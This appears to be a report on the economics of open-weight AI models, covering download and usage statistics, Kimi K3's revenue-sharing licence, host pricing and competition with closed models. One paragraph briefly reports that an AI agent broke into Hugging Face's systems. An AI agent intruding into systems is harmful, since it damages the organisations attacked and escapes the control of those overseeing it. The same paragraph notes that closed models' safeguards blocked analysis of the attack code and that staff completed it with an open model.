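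Other developers also show a gap between downloads and use on OpenRouter. In December 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. By January it had 27.2% of the tokens among OpenRouter's leading open models, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Meta's Llama, by contrast, had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten by August 2025, but its 8-billion-parameter version from 2024 was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026. The available measures all show China overtaking the United States, but they differ on which Chinese company matters most, so Lambert and Brand's conclusion that they all show the same trends is only partly right.

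Download data also provide more direct evidence of local deployment. An account called lmstudio-community received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any model developer. The account offers other organisations' models repackaged for LM Studio, a program that runs them on a personal computer. Volunteers do much of this repackaging. By August 2026, Hugging Face held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for local use, and Alibaba's Qwen team had made only 54 of them. How often people run these models, and for what, is unknown.

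Amodei's account of big models that someone has to host in the cloud fits OpenRouter's token data well. But it leaves out small models, which may be used for a lot of routine work on machines that researchers can't observe.

Size also complicates comparisons between countries, because a developer that publishes many small models will collect more downloads than one that publishes a few large ones. Lambert and Brand therefore propose a relative adoption metric, which compares each model with others of similar size at the same age:

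**relative adoption = the model's downloads so many days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age**

The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days. The tenth-ranked model in its class had about 1.5 million at that age, so Qwen's score, the ratio of the two, was about 4. Some American models scored much higher. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after six months, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19 after two weeks and 11 after two months, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1.

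Lambert and Brand take this as a sign of the relative popularity of American models, but the evidence is mixed. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also reached 20 after a month, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 climbed from 1.6 to 9.6 over three months. GPT-OSS and Nemotron also face weak competition in their size class, 100 to 250 billion parameters. By May 2026, GPT-OSS had 37.8 million downloads, while the runner-up, an older French model, had 6.1 million. OpenAI and NVIDIA succeeded in finding a size that many people wanted and few rivals offered, but two models are not enough to show a general preference for American ones.

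### Use by companies and researchers

Spending records give a much lower estimate of business use than OpenRouter does. Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' expenses, tracks what its customers pay for AI. In July 2026, 6.1% of customers that bought AI paid for a model-serving platform, the kind of host that sells access to open models, up from 4.5% in January. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports this along with Ramp's market-share figures, 43.5% for Anthropic and 39.7% for OpenAI. Ramp's economist found no sign yet that the growth of open models had reduced spending on either company.

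The 6.1% is a share of firms, not of tokens or money, and it will leave out some users of open models. A firm that buys K3 through Microsoft's cloud or runs Qwen on servers it already rents may appear to be paying an ordinary cloud bill. A firm also won't appear if it uses an open model inside someone else's product, as Cursor's customers did with Kimi before they knew about it.

Some companies have said which open models they use. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent because it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also used models from OpenAI and Google. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters announced that a model it had developed from Qwen would take over document-review tasks that had previously run on Claude. Harvey, a legal software company that counts OpenAI among its investors, used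 to customise closed models but has now trained its own model, Harvey Tenet, on top of Kimi K3.

These firms are not typical customers, because they have enough specialised work to make training worthwhile. They also had reasons to publicise their choice, unlike a company embarrassed about using a Chinese model.

After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis by running a quantized copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, a use that no marketplace or spending survey would have recorded.

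Researchers usually choose open models. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's autumn analysis, reports that papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading machine-learning conferences. Researchers often need to alter a model or look inside it, so their choices are a poor guide to what businesses use.

The best-known statistic about business use, that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese AI models, misstates an estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025 The Economist quoted him as saying there was an 80% chance that a start-up pitching to the firm was using a Chinese open model. Casado then explained that he meant 80% of the start-ups that used open models, and that only 20% to 30% of start-ups did. Together, those figures imply that 16% to 24% of start-ups used Chinese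 open models. They are based on his impression of the companies that sought money from his firm, not on a survey.

### Use by country

Estimates for individual countries mostly concern DeepSeek. In January 2026, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so DeepSeek faces little American competition there. In Africa, price is a more likely explanation, since DeepSeek's chatbot is free.

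People who use the free chatbot are on DeepSeek's own service and would notice no difference if DeepSeek had never published its weights. These figures are good evidence that a Chinese company has found users abroad, but they are of little use for measuring how widely its open weights are used, because other companies in the same countries may be running them without Microsoft being able to tell.

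Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and also sells the models through its own cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, as Rai reports. A bank in Jakarta could therefore use Qwen through Alibaba, through another host or on its own servers, and all three would usually count the same in a national adoption figure.

Some governments use open weights to build their own models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops a family of models called Sea-Lion for the languages of Southeast Asia. Earlier versions were built on American models, but in November 2025 the programme released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore controls the new model's further training and can run it wherever it likes, though Alibaba did the initial training, which cost far more.

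In mid-2025, South Korea's government chose five organisations, including LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, to produce competitive domestic models. By February 2026, three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. In March, the country announced a data-centre partnership with Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models, so South Korea's plans combine domestic and foreign models.

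## Who earns money when others host the model

Heavy use of an open model can bring its developer no income. Alibaba released its mid-2025 Qwen models under the permissive Apache licence, so a firm can run one on its own servers without paying Alibaba, and a host that sells access by the token can keep all the revenue. Ten days after Alibaba published a Qwen coding model, the American chip company Cerebras was selling subscriptions to it for $50 and $200 a month, as Willison noted at the time.

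The value a release creates is therefore a different quantity from the value its developer captures. For a single sale by a third-party host,

**value created = (benefit to the customer − price) + (price − cost of serving − developer's fee) + developer's fee**

The value created by a sale is the sum of the customer's gain (the summary's value minus its price), the host's gain (the price minus the serving cost and the licence fee), and the developer's fee. The price and the fee cancel out, so they affect the total only if they deter some customers. Suppose a law firm pays 45 cents for a contract summary that saves it an hour worth $100, and the host spends 18 cents serving the request. The sale creates $99.82 of value, of which the firm keeps $99.55, leaving 27 cents for the host and the developer. If the developer takes 30% of the price, each gets 13.5 cents. If the licence has no fee, the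 host gets all 27 cents.

### Earning from weights that are free to download

A developer that releases a model's weights can still sell its own API, and it starts with some advantages over other hosts. Moonshot was the only company offering K3 for the first eleven days, and it put K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October with a promise to release the weights by 4 November. It also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that, according to Willison, runs two to three times faster for twice the price. For customers who prefer to buy through Amazon, Moonshot sells its API on AWS Marketplace, where it offers a fast version of an older coding model, K2.7 Code.

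Publishing a model's weights can bring customers to that API. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones. Programmers then found the models good and cheap for coding, and by July 2026 the release of K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. But customers who discover a model this way may buy access to it from another host.

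Alibaba has another source of income because it owns a large cloud business. A company that uses Qwen on Alibaba's cloud pays Alibaba for the computing, whatever the licence allows elsewhere. Interconnected adds that Alibaba has also tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, which gives customers a reason to use that cloud.

NVIDIA sells chips, which are a complement to AI models because people need them to run the models. When models are cheap or free, more people run them and more companies need chips. NVIDIA publishes its own open models. It also helps companies deploy other developers' open models, including Chinese ones (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). It can therefore profit from K3 whether or not K3 beats its rivals.

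Start-ups also rely on investors' money. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026, over six times its annualised revenue in June. Investors expect later income, so their money only delays the need to work out how the company will earn it. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong, which makes that need more urgent.

### A model of openness and fees

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when openness is profitable for a developer, using an economic model with two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer is the only supplier. A deployer, a company that adapts a model into an application, pays the incumbent a fee for each unit of use. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at a low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

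The incumbent chooses a high or a low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness covers whatever makes the model easier to adapt, including access to the weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. Better applications attract more use, so the model lets one number, Q, stand for both quality and use. In the first period,

**cost of adaptation = aQ² ÷ (1 + η)**

where a is a constant. If the deployer earns θ per unit of use and pays a fee of w, its most profitable choice is

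**Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) ÷ 2a**

Use therefore rises with openness and falls with the fee.

Openness has a price in the second period, because the incumbent's published tools and configurations also help the deployer adapt the entrant's model. They divide the cost of switching by 1 + η. The deployer's experience pulls in the other direction. It divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer has learned about the incumbent's model from each unit of use. The incumbent has to match the entrant's low fee in this period, so the deployer stays if

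**kQ ≥ η**

with Q and η at their first-period levels. This leaves the incumbent with three strategies worth considering.

- Harvest: charge the high fee, be fully open and let the deployer leave.
- Defend: charge the high fee, but restrict openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. The incumbent can then be fairly open and still keep the deployer.

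The table applies the formulas to values from Xu and colleagues' illustrations: θ = 5, a = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strength of learning, k | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Use in period 1 | Use in period 2 | Incumbent's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1, on the entrant's model | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
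| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 |

As learning gets stronger, openness falls sharply and then recovers. One developer may therefore be open because it expects to lose the customer anyway, while another is almost as open because it is confident of keeping the customer.

Xu and colleagues also ask what happens if a government requires full openness. An incumbent that would have chosen Harvest changes nothing. One that would have chosen Defend becomes more open at the same fee, and total welfare, the sum of all the companies' profits and the users' benefit, goes up. If the incumbent would have chosen Dominate, the requirement can lower welfare, a result Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. Full openness makes the deployer impossible to keep, so the incumbent has no reason to build up its experience with a low fee and charges the high one instead. In the table's last row,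 use in the first period would drop from 5.4 to 3.1, use in the second would rise only from 13.6 to 14.1, and welfare would fall by about 3%.

With these numbers, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the model covers. At lower values of k, the requirement raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. Xu and colleagues show in an extension that the trap may also disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to another developer's model. A programmer who can change models by editing a name in a request to OpenRouter probably keeps most of that experience. A company like Cursor, which trained Kimi's weights to work with its own tools, would lose more by switching.

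For open-weight models, the most important assumption is that the incumbent alone sets the price of its service. Harvest combines full openness with a high fee, but a developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence can't count on that fee, because any host can sell the same model for less. The economic model includes no serving costs, so the whole fee is income. If competing hosts reduced the fee to zero in the Harvest example, first-period use would double to 6.25 and the release would create more value in that period than under any of the three strategies, but the incumbent would earn nothing.

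Xu and colleagues have in mind companies that host their own models, such as Alibaba, but Alibaba doesn't control the price everywhere its models are sold. In February 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* that it would sell one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, along with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai.

The model also assumes that the two developers' systems are equally capable and that the deployer considers only its profit in the current period. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. When AI models improve at that rate, a deployer may switch because a rival's model is better, even if it has learned a lot about the old one.

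### What Kimi K3's licence charges for

Moonshot's earlier licences did little to make hosts pay. Willison reports that the licences from K2 in July 2025 to K2.5 in January 2026 added only one requirement to the standard MIT terms, that very large products display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps this rule and also requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot. In terms of Xu and colleagues' model, Moonshot gave up a little openness to regain some control over the fee.

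Moonshot AI's licence applies the requirement to any company with a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving others access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The $20 million threshold applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, from every line of business, over any 12 consecutive months. The licence leaves the fee to the agreement. Because of its definitions and exemptions, companies that all make money with the same weights have quite different obligations.

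| Company | Does it need an agreement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, selling K3 by the token | Yes | Its group revenue is far above the threshold, however little of it comes from K3 |
| A new host whose group takes in $5 million a year | No | It is below the threshold |
| OpenRouter, passing requests to other hosts | No | The definition excludes relaying requests to models that others host |
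| A bank running K3 for its own staff | No | The licence exempts internal use |
| Harvey, selling legal software built on K3 | Probably not | The definition excludes products that embed the model in specific features |
| Runpod, renting a server to a customer who installs K3 | Probably not | The customer runs the model |

Harvey would still have to display the name "Kimi K3" if the product passed 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. This requirement would not apply if Harvey got the model from Moonshot or one of its certified hosting partners, which gives product makers a small reason to use a host that pays Moonshot.

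Microsoft's position is less clear. It sells K3 on its Azure cloud, but Fireworks runs the model. If Microsoft is only relaying requests, it may not need its own agreement, and any payment to Moonshot would come from Fireworks.

The licence therefore requires payment from companies that sell the model itself, but not from those that sell finished products or rent out machines, even though both groups may earn a good deal from K3.

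### How a revenue share affects prices

Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3 services (*China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, 2026). The effect of such a revenue share on prices depends on how hard hosts compete.

Let c be a host's cost per million tokens, including a normal return on its investment, and let s be the developer's share of revenue. At a price of p, the host keeps (1 − s)p, and it loses money unless this covers c. So

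**lowest viable price = c ÷ (1 − s)**

If the developer's share of revenue is 30%, a host with cost c must charge c ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43c, to break even. The increase is 43% of cost rather than 30% because the host also pays the developer a share of the increase.

K3's first hosts were far from that limit. Output from Kummer's rented server cost $3.01 per million tokens when the server was full, so a host paying a 30% share would have had to charge at least $4.30 to break even. Most hosts charged $15, the same as Moonshot. The fee alone can't explain that price. Moonshot was short of capacity at the time, so hosts had little reason to undercut it. They may also have agreed to charge its price, or copied it until they knew their own costs.

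Servers are seldom full in practice, however, and a revenue share means a host must sell more of its capacity to cover its rent. At $15 per million output tokens, a host paying the same rent as Kummer's team covers it by selling 20% of the server's maximum output, or 29% if it gives up a 30% share of revenue. At $7.50, which Doubleword charges for overnight work, the share raises the figure from 40% to 57%, so it is hardest on hosts that compete on price.

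The next table divides $1,000 of sales, assuming the server runs at half capacity. Serving then costs $6.02 per million output tokens. The calculation ignores income from input tokens. The host must pay its staff and other expenses out of what remains.

| Arrangement | Price per million output tokens | To the developer | To the supplier of the servers | Left for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, high price | $15.00 | $0 | $401 | $599 |
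| 30% share, high price | $15.00 | $300 | $401 | $299 |
| Permissive licence, price down to serving cost | $6.02 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 30% share, price down to the lowest viable level | $8.60 | $300 | $700 | $0 |
| Developer sells through its own API | $15.00 | $599 | $401 | No host |

At the high price, the developer's $300 fee comes out of the host's margin, and customers pay no more than before. Once competition has removed that margin, customers pay the whole fee through a higher price. The company that owns the servers always gets paid, and its share of what customers pay is largest when hosts compete hardest. Amazon has an advantage over hosts that rent because it owns its servers and keeps that share too.

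In the table, at a price of $15, Moonshot makes $599 from $1,000 of its own sales and $300 from $1,000 of a host's, so it would rather serve the customer itself if it has the chips. At $8.60, with the same serving costs as a host, it would make $300 either way. But Moonshot doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone, and getting 30% of a host's sale is clearly better than turning the customer away and earning nothing.

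### Kimi and DeepSeek compared

R1's MIT licence lets anyone sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. Bresnick reports that by November 2026, at least 16 hosts based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model. If DeepSeek still uses R1's terms, these hosts owe it nothing, and $1,000 of their sales is divided as shown in the rows for a permissive licence.

Many hosts sell DeepSeek's model and pay no fee for it, so its price should end up closer to serving cost than K3's does. The number of hosts is only weak evidence that this has happened, because some may offer the model mainly to fill out their catalogue, and others may charge more for speed, reliability or acceptable contract terms. A very low price can also mean that a host is serving a degraded version.

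Kimi's price has fallen, but Moonshot itself led the cut. In October it priced K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. The next month Microsoft (2026) listed the same model on Azure, again with Fireworks running it, at $2.05 and $10.35, which is 2.5% and 3.5% above Moonshot's prices. This suggests that customers pay slightly more to buy Kimi from an American cloud, and that the developer's list price is still the reference point more than three months after K3's weights came out. Azure is only one host, though, and Doubleword's discount shows that other hosts depart from the list price when they offer a different service.

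A licence like K3's may also slow a model's spread. Amazon offered Kimi K2.5, which hosts could offer without permission, two weeks after its release. It offered K3 about eight weeks after the weights were published. Negotiation is one likely cause of the delay, but K3 is nearly three times as large as K2.5, so Amazon may have needed the time to find enough chips.

### Whether the American clouds agreed to pay

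In late August, Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still at an early stage. Reuters' sources listed revenue sharing, access to data and the auditing of token use among the unresolved issues. Moonshot needs reliable token counts to bill a host, but only the host knows how many tokens it has sold. A cloud company will be reluctant to let a supplier inspect its customers' activity, especially when those customers chose an American host to keep their text away from a Chinese company.

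Amazon appears to have settled first. On 21 September, 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported for the business newspaper Yicai that K3 was available on Bedrock and that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. Moonshot's income depends on how much customers use the model. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors, has a similar deal for its cloud. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* gave the same account that day. Neither report included a percentage, so it isn't known whether Moonshot got the 30% it wanted.

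The evidence that Microsoft and Google have revenue-sharing agreements with Moonshot is weaker than the evidence for Amazon. TMTPost described the arrangement as the first in which a Chinese developer had supplied the world's three largest clouds for a share of revenue, but of the three, it named only Amazon as selling K3. Yicai wrote that Moonshot was still pursuing agreements with several foreign clouds. Microsoft's K3.1 Pro listing in November still relied on Fireworks, which is consistent with Microsoft having no direct agreement with Moonshot.

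Smaller companies had signed earlier. Reuters' sources mentioned deals with some smaller cloud platforms, and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, announced in July that it would share revenue with Moonshot. Alibaba has copied the idea by seeking payments from major users of its own new open model. The contracts have a drawback for Moonshot, because the US government could forbid American companies to do business with Moonshot more easily than it could ban a free download.

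### What developers and hosts earn

Chinese developers' incomes grew quickly in 2026 but are hard to compare. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* collects figures for four of these developers. Some figures are revenue already received. Others are "ARR", which may mean either annual recurring revenue, from subscriptions and similar contracts, or annual run rate, which projects all recent revenue over a year.

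| Developer | Revenue received in 2026 | ARR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 475 million yuan (about $71 million), January to July | No figure |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | 954 million yuan (about $142 million), January to June | $1.6 billion in August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million in August |
| Moonshot | No figure | Over $100 million in early March, over $300 million in mid-June |

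The two columns can give very different impressions of the same company. If Zhipu's $1.6 billion is a run rate, the company was taking in about $133 million a month in August, almost as much as in the whole first half of the year. Zhipu may have grown that fast, but an investor who reads the figure as a year's income would be badly misled.

DeepSeek's revenue is small for a company with so many users. The 475 million yuan was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which implies that it earned only around $7 million in a year when its models processed more text on OpenRouter than any other open-model developer's. This is partly because its permissive licence let other hosts keep what they earned from those models, and partly because DeepSeek offers its chatbot for free. A permissive licence evidently doesn't stop a developer from building a large business of its own. Zhipu released its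 July 2025 models under the same MIT licence and now reports far higher income.

A developer that sells through its own API has to pay for the computing, while a host's payment under a revenue share is nearly all profit. Moonshot therefore makes more profit on a dollar from Amazon than on a dollar from its own API customers.

There is less evidence about what hosts earn, because the large clouds don't report sales of open models such as Kimi and DeepSeek separately from their total cloud revenue. In *China's Token Exports Are Exploding*, Liao tries to infer their earnings from OpenRouter's records. Customers billed in mainland China accounted for only 6% of the tokens there, and customers billed in the United States for 47%. Liao concludes that most use of Chinese open models takes place abroad and that the profit will go first to the companies that host the models and bill for them, above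 all Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The billing data record where customers pay from, not which company hosts the model, and a customer in Chicago can still choose DeepSeek's own API. Companies in China also have little reason to buy Chinese models through an American marketplace, so their share of total use must be larger than 6%. Even if foreign hosts collect most of the revenue, they may not keep it as profit. Hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI run models on infrastructure built around American chips, and when they compete on price, their income passes to server owners and chipmakers.

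Liao's argument is stronger on who has the customer relationship. A business that buys through Amazon gets one bill, one set of access controls and one contract for dozens of models, and it can replace Kimi with DeepSeek more easily than it can replace Amazon. Liao wrote before K3, when hosts owed Moonshot nothing, and acknowledged that developers could earn more if they controlled the point where customers pay. The K3 licence gives Moonshot a claim on hosts' revenue without that control, but the sums are still modest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* that investors valued the company at over $30 billion in July, about 100 times its ARR in June. Hosts would need to sell $1 billion of Kimi a year for Moonshot to double that $300 million ARR from a 30% share alone.

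## Competition between open and closed models

Cheap open models can cost closed developers money in two ways. Customers may move work to the open models, which economists call substitution, or they may stay only because the closed developer charges less than it otherwise would. Usage statistics can show the lost customers but not the lower prices.

Moving also costs something. A customer's switching cost is everything it spends on changing models apart from the new model's price, such as rewriting prompts, retesting software and getting a new supplier approved. It adds to what a closed developer can charge:

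**highest price a customer will pay for the closed model = price of the open model + value of the closed model's advantages + switching cost per task**

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models restrain closed ones mainly by giving customers a credible alternative. Suppose the law firm uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to summarize contracts. At July 2026 prices, each summary costs 80 cents, compared with 45 cents from Kimi K3. The firm thinks GPT's summaries are worth 20 cents more, and switching would cost it $3,000, or 30 cents a contract over 10,000 contracts. It will therefore pay OpenAI up to 95 cents, so it stays. If a host then offers K3 at half price, that limit falls to 72.5 cents, and OpenAI must cut its price by at least 7.5 cents or lose the firm. If OpenAI makes the cut, the firm still doesn't switch, but OpenAI earns less.

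The price per token can make that alternative look cheaper than it is. The next table uses figures collected in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) and adds the cost of the contract summary.

| Model | Weights | Contract summary | Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.45 | $2,437 | 33 |
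| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $0.80 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $0.75 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $1.50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $0.26 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.18 | $712 | 177 |

K3 costs 44% less than GPT-5.6 Sol for the same number of output tokens, but it was only 29% cheaper on the tests, where it generated about twice as many tokens as the typical model. Grok 4.5, a closed model that scores slightly lower, was far cheaper than K3. Open models therefore compete with cheap closed models as well as expensive ones.

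### How customers respond to price

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use on OpenRouter against its average cost per token. On the trendline, a 10% lower price goes with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. They conclude that demand is "relatively price-inelastic", meaning customers respond little to price.

The trendline doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares different models, and better models tend to cost more. In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and was used about 1.5 times as much. Claude's strengths offset its higher price, so the comparison can't show how many customers either company would gain by cutting its price. Measuring that would require a case where the price changed and the model stayed the same.

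Many hosts sell the same open model at different prices, so researchers can measure how price affects use without differences in model quality distorting the result. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used daily data on each host of each open model on OpenRouter. A 10% lower price was associated with about 6% more use across all models, and about 12% more when comparing only hosts of the same model. The first figure is lower because it also reflects differences in quality between models.

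Even the higher figure doesn't show whether Kimi takes business from Claude. Customers can very easily switch hosts while keeping the same model, and OpenRouter's software may choose the cheaper host automatically. The relevant measure of competition is the cross-price response, which is how much the use of a closed model falls when an open model gets cheaper.

Model launches offer some indirect evidence about how models compete. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the leading models from other companies barely changed. In August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed coding model that was free in one popular programming tool. Within a week it had a large share of usage on OpenRouter, with no visible effect on the growth of other leading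 models. Customers seem to have replaced one Claude model with the next and used the cheap model for new work. But the comparison covers only about 20 days on each side of a launch, so it would miss companies that spend months testing a replacement.

### Nagle and Yue's estimate of unused savings

In 2025, many customers paid for closed models when open ones looked both better and cheaper. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue between May and September. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The average time open models took to match the best closed model's GPQA score fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

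Nagle and Yue then simulated a mass switch to estimate what customers could have saved:

1. For each closed model in each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price.
2. Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's use to it.
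3. They calculated the new bill. It was 57% to 80% lower, depending on whether they chose the best, the cheapest or the best-value replacement. Their middle estimate was 70.6%.
4. They applied that percentage to the whole market for access to models through APIs, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025. The result was a saving of $24.8 billion.

The last step is the least reliable. OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of the market. The $35.1 billion is a projection from an estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year, and it implies that spending roughly tripled in the second half. If spending had stayed level, the same method would give a saving of about $12 billion.

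The simulation also assumes that a higher benchmark score means better results on the customer's own work, that switching costs nothing, that the cheapest host is as good as any other, and that prices stay the same while most of the market moves to open models. Closed developers would surely cut some prices before losing that much business. Most of the saving would be a transfer from closed developers to their customers, not new value.

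How much of the saving is real depends on why customers stay with closed models. Some could gain by switching but may not know that a better and cheaper model exists, or may wrongly believe that a Chinese model sends their text to China even when they run it themselves. Others may be paying more for something they want, such as a large supplier to hold responsible when something goes wrong, or to keep using a model whose behavior they have tuned their software to. Nagle and Yue list both kinds of explanation but can't separate them with their data.

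They also ran the simulation in reverse, removing open models and moving their users to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. This raised the market's annual bill by only $350 million to $1.23 billion, partly because some closed models, such as Google's Flash Lite, are very cheap. Customers could therefore save some of the $24.8 billion by switching from an expensive closed model to a cheaper closed one.

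### What changed in 2026

Closed models no longer account for most use of OpenRouter. In Taboga's estimates of weekly use below, the figures for the four large American developers count only their closed models.

| Week beginning | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
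| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The "other" column includes closed models from smaller developers, so it overstates the use of open models. But Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, also reports a large majority for open models, 69.1% of the tokens from named models.

Even so, use of the four companies' models nearly tripled in the six months when their share fell sharply. The other models' growth may include both work that would otherwise have gone to Claude or GPT and work that nobody would have bought at Claude or GPT prices. The totals don't show how much of each there was.

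Closed developers may also still collect most of the revenue, which matters much more to them than their share of tokens. If the average prices from Nagle and Yue's study still held, closed models with 31% of the tokens would take about 78% of the revenue. This is only a rough estimate, because prices have changed since then and K3 costs far more than most open models did in 2025.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than most, and that they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud, where customers looked more settled. In mid-2025, about half of the firms there used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest did over 90% of their work with one.

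Some companies have switched. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Thomson Reuters has moved some document review from Claude to a model it built on Qwen. But in July, Ramp's spending records for American firms showed no sign that open models had reduced spending on Anthropic or OpenAI. An index of spending on tokens had fallen by June. Citadel Securities' *Tokenomics* (2026) suggests this may partly reflect a move to cheaper models, but the index also falls when developers cut their prices. The 2026 evidence therefore contradicts Nagle and Yue's account for customers who can change models easily, but it is much weaker for large companies.

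### Price pressure on closed developers

Closed developers made few price cuts in 2025, though one might expect frequent cuts if open models were forcing them to charge less. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, the price of a closed model changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. Closed developers usually kept a model at its launch price and released its successor at a similar price.

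When a model improves but its price stays the same, customers can still pay less for a given job if a cheaper model can now do it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to November 2025. For the best-value models, it fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They reasoned that hosts have to sell open models near cost, so falling prices for open models mostly reflect better technology. If closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, their developers' profit margins are probably shrinking too.

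Closed models got cheaper slightly faster, mainly because prices dropped suddenly among models of middling ability. Gundlach and colleagues call this a hint of competition, but it is only a hint because their trendline fits poorly in that range. The competition may also have come from other closed developers. At the end of the period, open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while most of the top models by ability were closed.

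Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Moonshot launched K3, shares in its Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%, while futures linked to the values of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga suggests that investors saw K3 mainly as a threat to companies that sell little besides similar models. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell finished products, such as coding agents, with tools, support and contractual guarantees that a file of weights doesn't include. Other news also moved markets that week, including a renewed war between the United States and Iran, so the size of the falls is a poor measure of K3's effect. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, though no public evidence shows that K3 prompted the release.

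### Cursor's Composer 2

A company that builds a product on a closed model can also become a competitor by fine-tuning an open one. When a programmer uses Cursor's Composer 2, for example, Cursor doesn't need to buy the answer from Anthropic or OpenAI. Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their estimate, so it doesn't include this kind of competition.

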